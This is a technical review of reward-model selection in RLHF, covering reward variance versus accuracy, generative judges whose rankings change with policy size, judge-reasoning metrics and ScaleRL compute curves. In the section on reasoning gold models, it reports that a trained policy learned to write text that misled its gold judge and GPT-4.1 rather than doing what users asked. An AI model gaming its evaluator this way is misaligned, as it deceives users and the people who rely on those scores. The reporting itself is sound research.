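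A small gradient at the start could still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the variance can grow no faster than in proportion to its own 4/3 power, so a small variance stays small for a long time. Meanwhile the parameters barely move, and neither the reward model's score nor the true quality can rise much. The time t needed to raise any reward by γ, including the true one, satisfies

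$$t \;\ge\; \frac{\min\{1-e^{-\gamma/9},\; 1-e^{-7/(3\beta)}\}}{8L^2J^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\bar V^{1/3}}$$

where V̄ is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts, and β the weight of the KL penalty. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The theorem assumes scores between −1 and 1, exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It also uses the largest J reached during training, so a network whose outputs became much more sensitive could in theory escape the slowdown. The bound can't forecast a training time. With 512-token responses, 8L² alone exceeds two million, so the guaranteed minimum is probably far below any real one.

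The bound does not depend on accuracy, so a reward model can rank every response correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow if the gaps between its scores are small enough. Razin and colleagues also prove that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can make training fast, provided it scores one good response far above all others and the starting policy already writes that response fairly often. They prove this second result only for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response.

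### Two reward models and two policies

In an invented example, six responses to one prompt have true qualities from 1 to 6. Policy 1 produces only the three worst, equally often, and the stronger policy 2 produces only the three best.

| True quality | Written by | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | Policy 1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | Policy 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
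| 4 | Policy 2 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 5 | Policy 2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 6 | Policy 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Reward model A orders all 15 pairs of responses correctly, and B orders 13. Their scores have the same standard deviation over all six responses, so neither is on a larger scale.

Suppose that training multiplies each response's probability by e^{τr}, where r is its score and τ grows as training continues. Average quality then initially rises at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and score. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation. For policy 1, the covariance is 0.07 with A and 0.33 with B, so quality initially rises about five times as fast with B, even though B is the less accurate reward model. For policy 2, it is 0.67 with A and 0.03 with B, so quality initially rises about twenty times as fast with A. A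 developer who briefly tested both reward models on the weaker policy would choose B and then use it to train the stronger policy, which would improve faster with A.

### A less accurate reward model that worked better

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, after fine-tuning it on example responses. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward model. They trained five proxy reward models on preference pairs from the policy, from the UltraFeedback dataset, or from a mixture of the two. They made a sixth by dividing the gold model's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which keeps the ranking of responses to each prompt but removes most of the spread in their scores.

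| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

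The policy was trained with RLOO for three passes over 8,284 prompts, with two responses per prompt. Training with the shrunken gold model raised the gold score significantly more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. Early in training, even the unmodified gold model raised the score more slowly than one of the proxies did.

After half a pass, reward variance correlated with the gain in gold score at 0.83, and accuracy on UltraFeedback correlated with it at −0.51. The correlation for accuracy is negative partly because the group includes the deliberately shrunken model. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. With only six reward models, though, the 95% interval for 0.83 runs from 0.07 to 0.98. The correlation for variance was lower in three further experiments with Pythia-1B, which changed the fine-tuning data or the gold model: 0.41, 0.26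 and 0.39.

Variance predicted the gain in the proxy's own score much better, with a correlation of 0.98 for the larger policy and 0.66 to 0.94 for the smaller one. This is partly arithmetic, because if a reward model's scores are twice as far apart, the same change in the policy raises its average score twice as much.

Best-of-N and the Berkeley experiment's offline DPO use only the order of the scores, so neither would reveal any of this. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

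### Winners that changed with the policy

In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to train six policies. They trained each combination three times, with one pass of RLOO per run. The table shows the average gain in gold score. "SFT" marks policies they fine-tuned themselves, and "Instruct" marks Meta's own instruction-tuned versions. The reward models are ordered by RewardBench score, from 90.9 down to 65.4.

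| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B SFT | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

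In the Llama SFT rows, RM-Tulu-V2-8B is best for the 1-billion-parameter policy and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B is best for the 3-billion-parameter one, so their ranking reverses after only a threefold increase in size. Both gaps are more than three standard errors, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the error. The best reward model for the Pythia policies also changes with size. In the last row, the differences are too small to identify a best reward model.

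The theory explains some of these changes, but not the ones that came with a change in size. As it predicts, the reward model with the higher reward variance gave the better result for both 1-billion-parameter Llama policies. For the SFT policy, this was RM-Tulu-V2-8B, which had a variance of 0.600 against 0.562 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, though the two were equally accurate on the policy's responses. For the Instruct policy, it was GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, with a variance of 0.323 against 0.299.

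Between the two Llama SFT sizes, however, the four reward models kept the same order by variance. The Pythia-2.8B results contradict the simple account. RM-Tulu-V2-8B had a higher variance than GRM-Llama-3.2-3B and was more accurate on both kinds of responses, but the policy trained with it gained 0.131, while the policy trained with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gained 0.167. The RM-Tulu-V2-8B policy did improve more on its own reward model's score. The wide gaps between that reward model's scores were apparently in less useful places, which neither average accuracy nor variance measures.

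GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which leads on RewardBench, had the highest average for all three of the larger policies, and for Pythia-2.8B the full order matched RewardBench. The reversals therefore also don't show that benchmarks become less useful as policies grow. With four reward models, the agreement with RewardBench could easily be chance.

### Whether the advantage survives a long run

The theorem concerns speed, and a slow reward model may still lead to a better policy in the end, as it does in the invented example. With B, policy 1 gains at most 0.15 points of quality, at τ = 1. It then loses that gain because B scores the mediocre one of its three responses highest. A overtakes B at a τ of about 1.8, and by τ = 10 A has added 0.58 points while B has added almost nothing.

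Razin and colleagues saw the same tendency in longer runs. With a proxy reward model, the gold score levelled off sooner than it did with the gold model, and it sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold score with less KL divergence. Razin and colleagues say their result on inaccurate reward models applies to the usual practice of training for only a few epochs.

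Wang and colleagues measured how long such a forecast stays accurate. They edited the reward model used to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy so that it gave more or less credit for features such as headers, lists and closing summaries, then continued training the policy from the same checkpoint. Before this training, they forecast each edit's effect from 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, using the covariance between the outcome of interest and the change in score. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranked the edits by their effect on the gap between proxy and gold scores with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking had reversed under both RLOO and GRPO.

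The three real upgrades of the reward model stayed in the same order. This is encouraging for developers, who choose between whole reward models rather than artificial edits, but three upgrades is a small sample. In an exploratory analysis, the incentives sometimes grew or changed sign when Wang and colleagues recomputed the covariance at a later checkpoint, so a single measurement at the start is not enough for a long training run.

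### Algorithms that rescale each group

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) points out that multiplying all the scores in a group by a positive constant doesn't change GRPO's updates, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If one response in a group of eight scores slightly higher than seven equal ones, it gets the same large update as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones.

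After the division, policy 1's initial gain in the invented example is 0.82 with A and 0.41 with B, and policy 2's gains are the same. The more accurate reward model now gives the larger initial gain with both policies. GRPO would also undo most of the harm from shrinking the gold model's rewards in the clearest experiment, because the shrunken rewards differ from the originals only by a constant factor on each prompt. Razin et al. did not report that experiment with GRPO.

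Razin et al. repeated the experiments with the three smallest policies in the table above using GRPO, and the best reward model still depended on the policy. But for the Llama-3.2-1B SFT policy, RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly best under RLOO and last under GRPO, where all four results were within 0.016. A ranking from RLOO may therefore not hold under GRPO, even with the same policy and reward models.

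A small spread in rewards can still do harm after rescaling, because rescaling also magnifies errors. If two responses are almost equally good, the sign of a tiny difference in score may be noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's gradient that is inversely proportional to the reward variance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the rescaling improved results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard with a Bradley-Terry style reward. With GRPO, a low-variance reward model is therefore more likely to make training noisy than slow, and the harm depends on whether its small differences in score are reliable.

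Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't help with RLOO either. Razin and colleagues warn that it amplifies noise, and in preliminary tests it did not change the trends. In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) instead change the spacing between scores. They keep each group's order and average but push the scores towards the two ends of the allowed range, and they report faster training than with ordinary GRPO. Since GRPO cancels any change of scale, the improvement presumably comes from the new spacing and not from the larger variance.

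Knowing that a run uses GRPO isn't enough to tell which case applies, because one variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by the standard deviation of rewards (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). A small study should use the same normalization as the planned run.

### What to measure on the large policy

A developer can't take reward variance from a benchmark or a smaller policy. For Llama-3.2-1B, the four reward models had variances of 0.50 to 0.64 with the SFT version and 0.26 to 0.34 with the Instruct version. The developer has to measure variance on responses sampled from the large policy, at the stage of training where reinforcement learning will begin.

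Measuring the variance requires no labels, and it shows which reward models barely separate the policy's responses. But the model with the highest variance isn't necessarily the best choice, since RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with all six policies and never gave the best result. The developer therefore also needs trusted grades for the same responses, from people or from checkable answers, to compute the covariance between grade and score within each prompt. If the planned algorithm divides scores by the group's standard deviation, the developer needs to do the same before computing the covariance. Repeating the measurement on later checkpoints of one realistic run would show whether the leading reward model stays ahead as the policy's responses change.

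All this takes far less compute than training. Razin and colleagues measured variance on 5,000 responses, which can be reused for every candidate reward model. Each of their three-pass training runs tested a single reward model and needed about 50,000 new responses, plus the policy updates. Wang and colleagues made their forecasts from 3,200 responses per starting policy, while each 200-step run generated 102,400. Human grading costs extra, but at the 30 cents per comparison that Dubois and colleagues paid, 5,000 comparisons would cost $1,500. Experts would charge much more to judge a frontier model's answers, but their fees would probably still be small compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

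## Generative reward models in 2026: rankings that change with policy size

Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model differed between policies of 1 and 3 billion parameters, but two sizes per model family are too few to show a trend. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two types of reward model on policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The two types performed about equally well with the smallest policy, but the type with the lower offline accuracy performed much better with the largest.

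Generative reward models, or judges, are language models that read a prompt and two responses and write which response is better. A direct-verdict judge writes only the verdict, while a reasoning judge writes its reasons first, which takes more computation. Early arguments for reasoning judges relied on offline accuracy. In *Generative Reward Models* (2024), a judge trained on its own reasoning matched Bradley-Terry reward models on familiar kinds of data and beat them by 10–45% on unfamiliar kinds.

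### Short stories and a learned gold model

The policies in the 2026 experiment wrote short stories. Raychev and colleagues took pairs of human-written stories from Reddit and counted the story with more votes as the better one. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs to predict the votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of unseen pairs. They used this model as the gold model to label nearly 22,000 story pairs, then trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on these labels.

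The direct-verdict judges learned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce given text, here the letter A or B. The reasoning judges learned by GRPO, making eight attempts at each pair and earning a reward whenever the final verdict matched the gold label, regardless of their reasoning. Because the judges differ in both training method and format, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

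Each judge then trained a policy by online DPO for about 460 steps. At every step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, the judge compared them in both orders, and the trainer dropped pairs where the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, a snapshot of the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of test prompts, and the gold model compared the snapshots' stories with one another. The resulting Elo ratings use the same formula as Chatbot Arena's scores.

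In offline tests, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels more often than the direct-verdict judges did at every size. But policies trained with the direct-verdict judges reached higher peak ratings in seven of the eight combinations of policy and judge size, and their peaks were an average of 126 points higher across all eight.

### A lead that grew with the policy

Four of the eight combinations use a 4-billion-parameter judge and differ only in policy size. The table shows the lead, in points, of the policy trained with the direct-verdict judge over the one trained with the reasoning judge. The last column gives the step at which the reasoning judge's policy reached its highest gold rating.

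| Policy size | Lead at the peak | 95% interval | Lead over the five best snapshots | 95% interval | Peak step, reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −35 | −134 to 49 | −19 | −59 to 25 | near the end |
| 1.7B | 113 | 43 to 176 | 94 | 48 to 134 | near the end |
| 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 | 141 | 93 to 189 | about 320 |
| 8B | 302 | 158 to 573 | 243 | 189 to 343 | about 130 |

At a lead of −35, the direct-verdict judge's policy should win 45% of the gold model's comparisons, and at a lead of 302 it should win 85%. A developer who tested both judges only on the smallest policy would probably choose the reasoning judge, which was slightly ahead there and more accurate offline, but that judge would be a much worse choice for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

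However, the interval for the smallest policy includes zero, so the data fit a tie that became a large lead better than they fit a true reversal. The direct-verdict judge led at every policy size from 1.7 billion parameters upwards. A test on the 1.7-billion-parameter policy would have picked the right judge for the 8-billion-parameter one but underestimated its lead by nearly two thirds. In Dou and colleagues' PPO runs, the ranking also held across policy sizes, but most of the gains did not.

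The intervals come from resampling the gold model's comparisons. They don't include variation between training runs, because Raychev and colleagues trained each combination only once, but the scatter among the eight combinations gives a rough idea of it. In a linear fit to the leads over the five best snapshots, which also allows for judge size, the lead rises by 57 points with each doubling of the policy (95% interval −6 to 119). If this line continued for six more doublings, to a policy of about 500 billion parameters, the lead could change by −35 to 715 points.

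Judge size had no such clear effect on the lead. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the lead at the peak was 41, 145, 135, 41 and 269 points for judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Going from a 4- to a 14-billion-parameter direct-verdict judge raised the same policy's peak rating from 1488 to 1719. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter judge (1507) did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter judge (1451).

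The type of judge also affects how best to divide parameters between judge and policy. With direct verdicts, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge did better than the reverse, averaging 1645 against 1513 over their five best snapshots. With reasoning judges, the larger judge and smaller policy did better, at 1488 against 1402. These are single runs, but they suggest that a division chosen with one type of judge may not be the best one for the other.

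### How the stopping step changes the answer

With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, larger policies peaked earlier. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked just over a quarter of the way through the run, while the two smallest policies peaked near the end. With the direct-verdict judge of the same size, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter policies peaked at steps 420 and 450.

Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they did not test this. Gao and colleagues found that policy size barely changed where the peak occurred, but they measured its position in KL divergence rather than training steps. The KL records from the newer runs are not reliable enough to show whether the results conflict. The values went through smoothing and other processing that, according to the paper, can't be fully reconstructed, and some are negative, which is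 impossible for a true KL divergence.

A developer who saw a 1.7-billion-parameter policy improve almost to the end of training and copied its step count would train the 8-billion-parameter policy for about 300 steps past its best. The 4-billion-parameter policy gives a sense of how much harm extra training can do. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from the reasoning judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Those gold ratings imply that the earlier version would beat the later one about 85% of the time.

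The size of the direct-verdict judge's lead therefore depends on which snapshots are compared. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, the reasoning judge's best result came near step 130, so the lead in best ratings could only grow after that. A study that stopped at that step would have reported a lead of at most 302 points and no decline. Across the eight combinations, policies trained with direct-verdict judges lost an average of 60 points between their best snapshot and their last, compared with 130 for those trained with reasoning judges. Comparing final policies instead of best snapshots would therefore raise the average lead from 126 points to nearly 200.

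Comparing judges by a single snapshot of each policy is risky because the ratings are noisy. Raychev and colleagues also trained a policy with an off-the-shelf 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which agreed with the gold labels on only 60% of pairs, compared with 83% after GRPO. At step 450, the policy with the trained judge led by 577 to 414. Ten steps later, the policy with the off-the-shelf judge had gained 128 points and led by 542 to 501. Averaging ratings over several snapshots is safer.

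The direct-verdict runs have the opposite problem, because their highest ratings came so close to the end that it is unclear how much further the ratings would have risen or when they would have started to fall. Runs several times longer could still change the ranking.

### A less accurate checkpoint that trained a better policy

The comparison between direct verdicts and reasoning changes two things at once, but a smaller experiment avoids this. Raychev and colleagues saved the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at seven points during its GRPO training and trained a policy with each version. The versions share a base model, dataset and training method, and differ only in how long they were trained.

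The judge's agreement with the gold labels rose from 79.2% of pairs after 250 steps of GRPO to 82.3% after 300 steps, but the 250-step checkpoint produced the better policy. Developers usually keep the most accurate checkpoint, which here would have meant choosing the 300-step one.

The result comes from one policy run per checkpoint and, given the jumps between snapshots, could be chance. These runs also used 40,000 prompts, less than half as many as the main ones, so the more accurate version might have caught up later. If the effect is real, the last 50 steps made the judge better at comparing human-written stories and worse at comparing the policy's stories. This is plausible because the judge was trained only on human-written stories and rewarded only for its verdict.

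### A gold model that resembles the winners

A gold model graded the stories, with no human grading. It is a direct-verdict judge trained with supervised fine-tuning, like the judges that won. Every model in the main experiment belongs to the Qwen3 family, but only the direct-verdict judges also share the gold model's format and training method, so they may share more of its mistakes than the other judges do.

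Raychev and colleagues ran one check with a different judge, an off-the-shelf Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It compared the best snapshots of 4-billion-parameter policies on 40 prompts per judge size. The direct-verdict side won 17 of 40 comparisons with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter judges, for a total of 42 of 80 (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%).

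The paper calls this result inconclusive. That is true of which side is better, but the result is hard to reconcile with a lead as large as the gold ratings imply. Under those ratings, the direct-verdict side should have won about 69% of the comparisons with the smaller judges and 82% with the larger ones, and both figures are above the corresponding intervals. Some of the shortfall may arise because the second judge saw each pair in only one order, which adds noise, and used different criteria. The rest suggests that much of the lead reflects preferences specific to the gold model.

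Preferences shared by the gold model and the direct-verdict judges could also explain why the lead grows with policy size. If larger policies drifted further from the human-written stories the gold model was trained on, these shared preferences would matter more, and the lead would grow without any real gain in quality. Raychev and colleagues raise shared preferences as an untested hypothesis and propose comparing the gold model with its unmodified parent on early and late stories.

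The stories themselves are a reason for caution, because with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a direct-verdict judge, 94% of those from the best-rated snapshot began with the same line. A gold model that is given two stories at a time can't detect this, but a user who asks for several stories would notice. The main results also cover only creative writing, where tastes vary and nobody can check an answer.

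### The opposite ranking under a reasoning gold model

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, reasons before it gives a score. They fine-tuned Qwen3 judges on its scores and used them to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold model scored policies trained with reasoning judges higher than those trained with direct-verdict judges. Whatever the judge's size, every policy trained with a direct-verdict judge got a high score from its own judge but a low one from the gold model.

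Liu and colleagues first trained their reasoning judges to imitate the gold model's written reasoning (distillation), then trained them with GRPO. When they skipped distillation, which made their method similar to that of Raychev and colleagues, the reasoning judges failed in the same way as the direct-verdict judges. The table compares six judges. It reports agreement with the gold model as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

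| Judge | Agreement with the gold model | Policy's final gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct verdict | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, direct verdict with criteria written by the gold model | 89.7 | low |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | low |
| 8B, reasoning, distillation and GRPO | 89.3 | high |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | low |
| 4B, reasoning, distillation and GRPO | 85.9 | high |

Offline agreement barely predicts the training outcome here. The judge with the highest agreement led to a low gold score, and the two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges led to opposite outcomes even though their agreement differed by less than one point.

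However, Liu and colleagues inspected over 100 outputs from one policy with high gold scores and found that it had learned to write text that misled the gold model instead of doing what the user asked. The 8-billion-parameter policy also misled GPT-4.1, the judge they used for Arena-Hard, and beat the baseline model there in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. The judges that imitated the gold model's reasoning apparently inherited its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to exploit one of these judges could also exploit the gold model.

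In both experiments, the winning judges were the ones most like the gold model, so developers can't tell from either result which type of judge would lead to responses that people prefer. A falling gold score is still evidence that a policy has exploited its judge, but a rising score is weaker evidence of quality, particularly late in a run.

The gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, apparently once the policies had learned the trick. An experiment that ended at step 600 would have recorded steady, modest improvement and missed the sharp rise, which is the most important result about these judges.

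### Checking the judge's reasons

If accuracy is a poor guide to judges, a better metric might examine their reasoning. *R-Align* begins with two judges of nearly equal accuracy. On the HelpSteer3 dataset, Qwen3-14B chose the better response 74.1% of the time, and RRM-32B, a 32-billion-parameter judge that reasons before choosing, did so 74.7% of the time. Each judge then provided the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with PPO. The policy's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B, but with RRM-32B its performance collapsed while the judge's reward kept rising.

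The judges differed in their reasons. Suppose someone writes about a presentation that went badly, and one reply is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points while the other is cold and clinical. A judge that prefers the sympathetic reply for its bullet points is right for the wrong reason, and a policy trained with it may learn to write bullet points. *R-Align* had Gemini 3 Pro write or compile a reference explanation for each pair, then checked whether the judge's explanation identified the same decisive factor. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B missed that factor in 59% of its correct verdicts, and Qwen3-14B missed it in 40%.

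*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models comparing two responses often gave the correct preference with a flawed critique, but almost never reached a correct answer in mathematics through invalid reasoning. A judge that guesses between two responses will be right about half the time, whereas a guess in mathematics is rarely right because a problem has many possible answers.

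The proposed metric is the share of pairs on which both the verdict and the reason are right. On HelpSteer3, its correlation with the average benchmark score of the trained policies was 0.947, compared with 0.366 for plain label accuracy. *R-Align* does not state how many judges it used to calculate these correlations, but the published scores give exactly the same values with seven: the six in its main comparison and RRM-32B, with a policy average of about 54.8. With seven judges, the 95% intervals run from 0.68 to 0.99 for the new metric and from −0.53 to 0.88 for label accuracy.

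Much of the contrast comes from RRM-32B alone, as the correlations without it show.

| Dataset | Label accuracy, all judges | Label accuracy, without RRM-32B | Verdict and reason, all judges | Verdict and reason, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Without RRM-32B, label accuracy predicts policy quality reasonably well, and the new metric is only somewhat better. The claim that accuracy fails and the new metric succeeds therefore depends largely on RRM-32B. It still belongs in the comparison, because developers need to detect judges that look fine offline but ruin the policies trained with them.

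The remaining six judges are also closely related, since all derive from Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B. Two of them were rewarded in training only when both the verdict and the reason were right. These two produced the best policy at each judge size, which supports the training method. The result also favors the metric, because the metric and the training method use the same criterion.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), from a second group, supports the general idea. Label accuracy could not cleanly separate GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro from weaker judges, but a measure of agreement with human reasons could. The paper reports that training on both signals raised that agreement from 25% to 37% and, in reinforcement learning, improved results on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2 by 7%. The 7% improvement is weak evidence of better writing, because Liu and colleagues' policy did so well on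 the same test by misleading the judge.

### Whether the new metric could survive a change of scale

*R-Align* trained policies of only one size, so it offers no direct evidence on scale. The mechanism it proposes should matter more in longer runs, because a judge that rewards bullet points does more harm the longer a policy trains against it. The mechanism would also help explain how the reasoning judges behaved in the story-writing experiment, where they were rewarded only for their verdicts. In *R-Align*, training on verdicts alone raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's label accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons from 40% to 47%.

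The effect on the policy was less clear. The policy averaged 59.4 with the more accurate but less sound version of the 14-billion-parameter judge, and 59.1 with the original. The 0.3-point gap may be noise, but it does not support the new metric.

The metric also has practical limits at larger scale. It needs written reasons, so developers can't use it to compare reasoning judges with direct-verdict judges or conventional reward models. It also treats Gemini 3 Pro's account of the decisive factor as correct. Gemini's assessments of a judge's reasons agreed well with those of human annotators, with an F1 score of 0.90 on 53 examples, but a frontier policy's responses may differ in ways that the reference model can't detect. Imitating a reference model's reasoning can also spread its weaknesses, as seems to have happened in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

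The reward in these PPO runs might not suit a stronger policy either. For each prompt, the judge compared the policy's response with a fixed one from a 10-billion-parameter model and gave +1 for a win and −1 otherwise. A much stronger policy would win almost every comparison, so nearly all its responses would earn the same reward. Razin and colleagues' result implies that training would then slow down, even if the judge's reasons were sound. The developer would need better reference responses, which might change the ranking of judges.

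Eight training runs could test the main claim about the metric. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B have almost the same label accuracy but give very different reasons, so a developer could use each of them to train a smaller and a larger policy, with two random seeds per policy. If all four runs with RRM-32B failed and none of those with Qwen3-14B did, the case for checking reasons would no longer depend on a single policy. If RRM-32B failed at only one size, the metric would have the same weakness as label accuracy.

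## ScaleRL: predicting long reinforcement learning runs from short ones

Most of the training runs described so far lasted a few hundred to a few thousand updates, so they can't show whether a lead at step 300 would last to step 7,000. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the early part of a run predicts the rest, using experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. The longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter policy for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours. That is about 130 times the GPU time of one of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, though on different hardware. Another run trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token, for 50,000 GPU-hours.

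These runs compared training recipes, not reward models. The policies solved mathematics problems, and a program checked each final answer and gave a reward of +1 or −1. ScaleRL, the recipe that performed best, combines existing techniques. The results are still relevant to reward models, because choosing between two reward models from short runs poses the same problem as choosing between two loss functions.

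### A curve with a ceiling

Every 100 steps, the policy attempted 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each. Khatri and colleagues modelled the pass rate R after C GPU-hours as

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises around that point. At three times C_mid, a run has made 75% of its gain if B = 1 and 90% if B = 2.

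Before fitting the curve, the researchers usually discarded data from the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate climbs quickly and doesn't yet follow a sigmoid. They then tried a grid of values for A and C_mid, found the best B for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

The curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the 100,000-hour run gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the run leveled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same data, which would mean that the policy eventually solves every problem.

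This test was less demanding than it sounds. According to the published coefficients, the run had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours, and doubling the compute took it to 98%. The second half therefore added at most three points to the pass rate, so a forecaster who repeated the last score would also have been nearly right. The Scout test was somewhat harder. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 16,000 hours and checked it up to 45,000, a range over which it rises from 90% to 98% of the eventual gain, or by at most six points. Both tests show that a stable run stays on its fitted curve once the curve has started to flatten, but they are much weaker evidence that the ceiling can be forecast while the run is still climbing steeply.

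### What raised the ceiling and what only changed the speed

Three repeats of the same ScaleRL run gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015 either way, so Khatri and colleagues treat 0.02 as the margin of error. The table shows the fitted coefficients for some of the larger runs.

| Run | Ceiling A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B policy, batch size 768, responses up to 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
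| Same, batch size 512 | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 |
| Same, batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Same, responses up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

A larger policy, a much larger batch and longer responses all raised the ceiling. The larger batch and longer responses also slowed the run, so C_mid was more than four times as large. Changing the number of responses per prompt while keeping the total batch size fixed made little difference to the ceiling or C_mid.

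The algorithmic choices that mattered most at first were the loss function and numerical precision. Replacing the loss from DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, with one called CISPO raised the ceiling considerably. Computing the policy's final layer in 32-bit precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. How rewards were normalized hardly mattered, and a different schedule for generating responses and updating the policy mostly made training faster. The paper isn't quite consistent about the schedule, since the abstract lists it among the choices that leave the ceiling almost unchanged, but an appendix says it changes the ceiling.

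Khatri and colleagues then started from the finished recipe and reversed one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all the differences in ceiling disappeared. The policy reached about the same ceiling with the DAPO loss as with CISPO, but more slowly (B was 1.77 with DAPO and 2.01 with CISPO). The precision fix also made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter policy, but it helped when they repeated the comparison on Scout. A developer who simplified the recipe using only the 8-billion-parameter results would have dropped a component that helped the larger model.

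So whether a choice raises the ceiling depends on the rest of the recipe. The same could be true of reward models, in which case differences in their ranking under a basic PPO setup might vanish in a well-tuned one. Nobody appears to have tested this by training against the same reward models with both a weak and a strong recipe.

### When the early leader loses

A recipe with a low ceiling can outperform one with a higher ceiling for a long time if it approaches its ceiling quickly. Suppose two hypothetical recipes both have R₀ = 0 and B = 1, so that each pass rate is A·C/(C + C_mid). Recipe one has a ceiling of 0.60 and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours, and recipe two has a ceiling of 0.70 and a C_mid of 3,000 GPU-hours.

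| GPU-hours | Recipe one | Recipe two |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.175 |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 11,000 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 30,000 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 100,000 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

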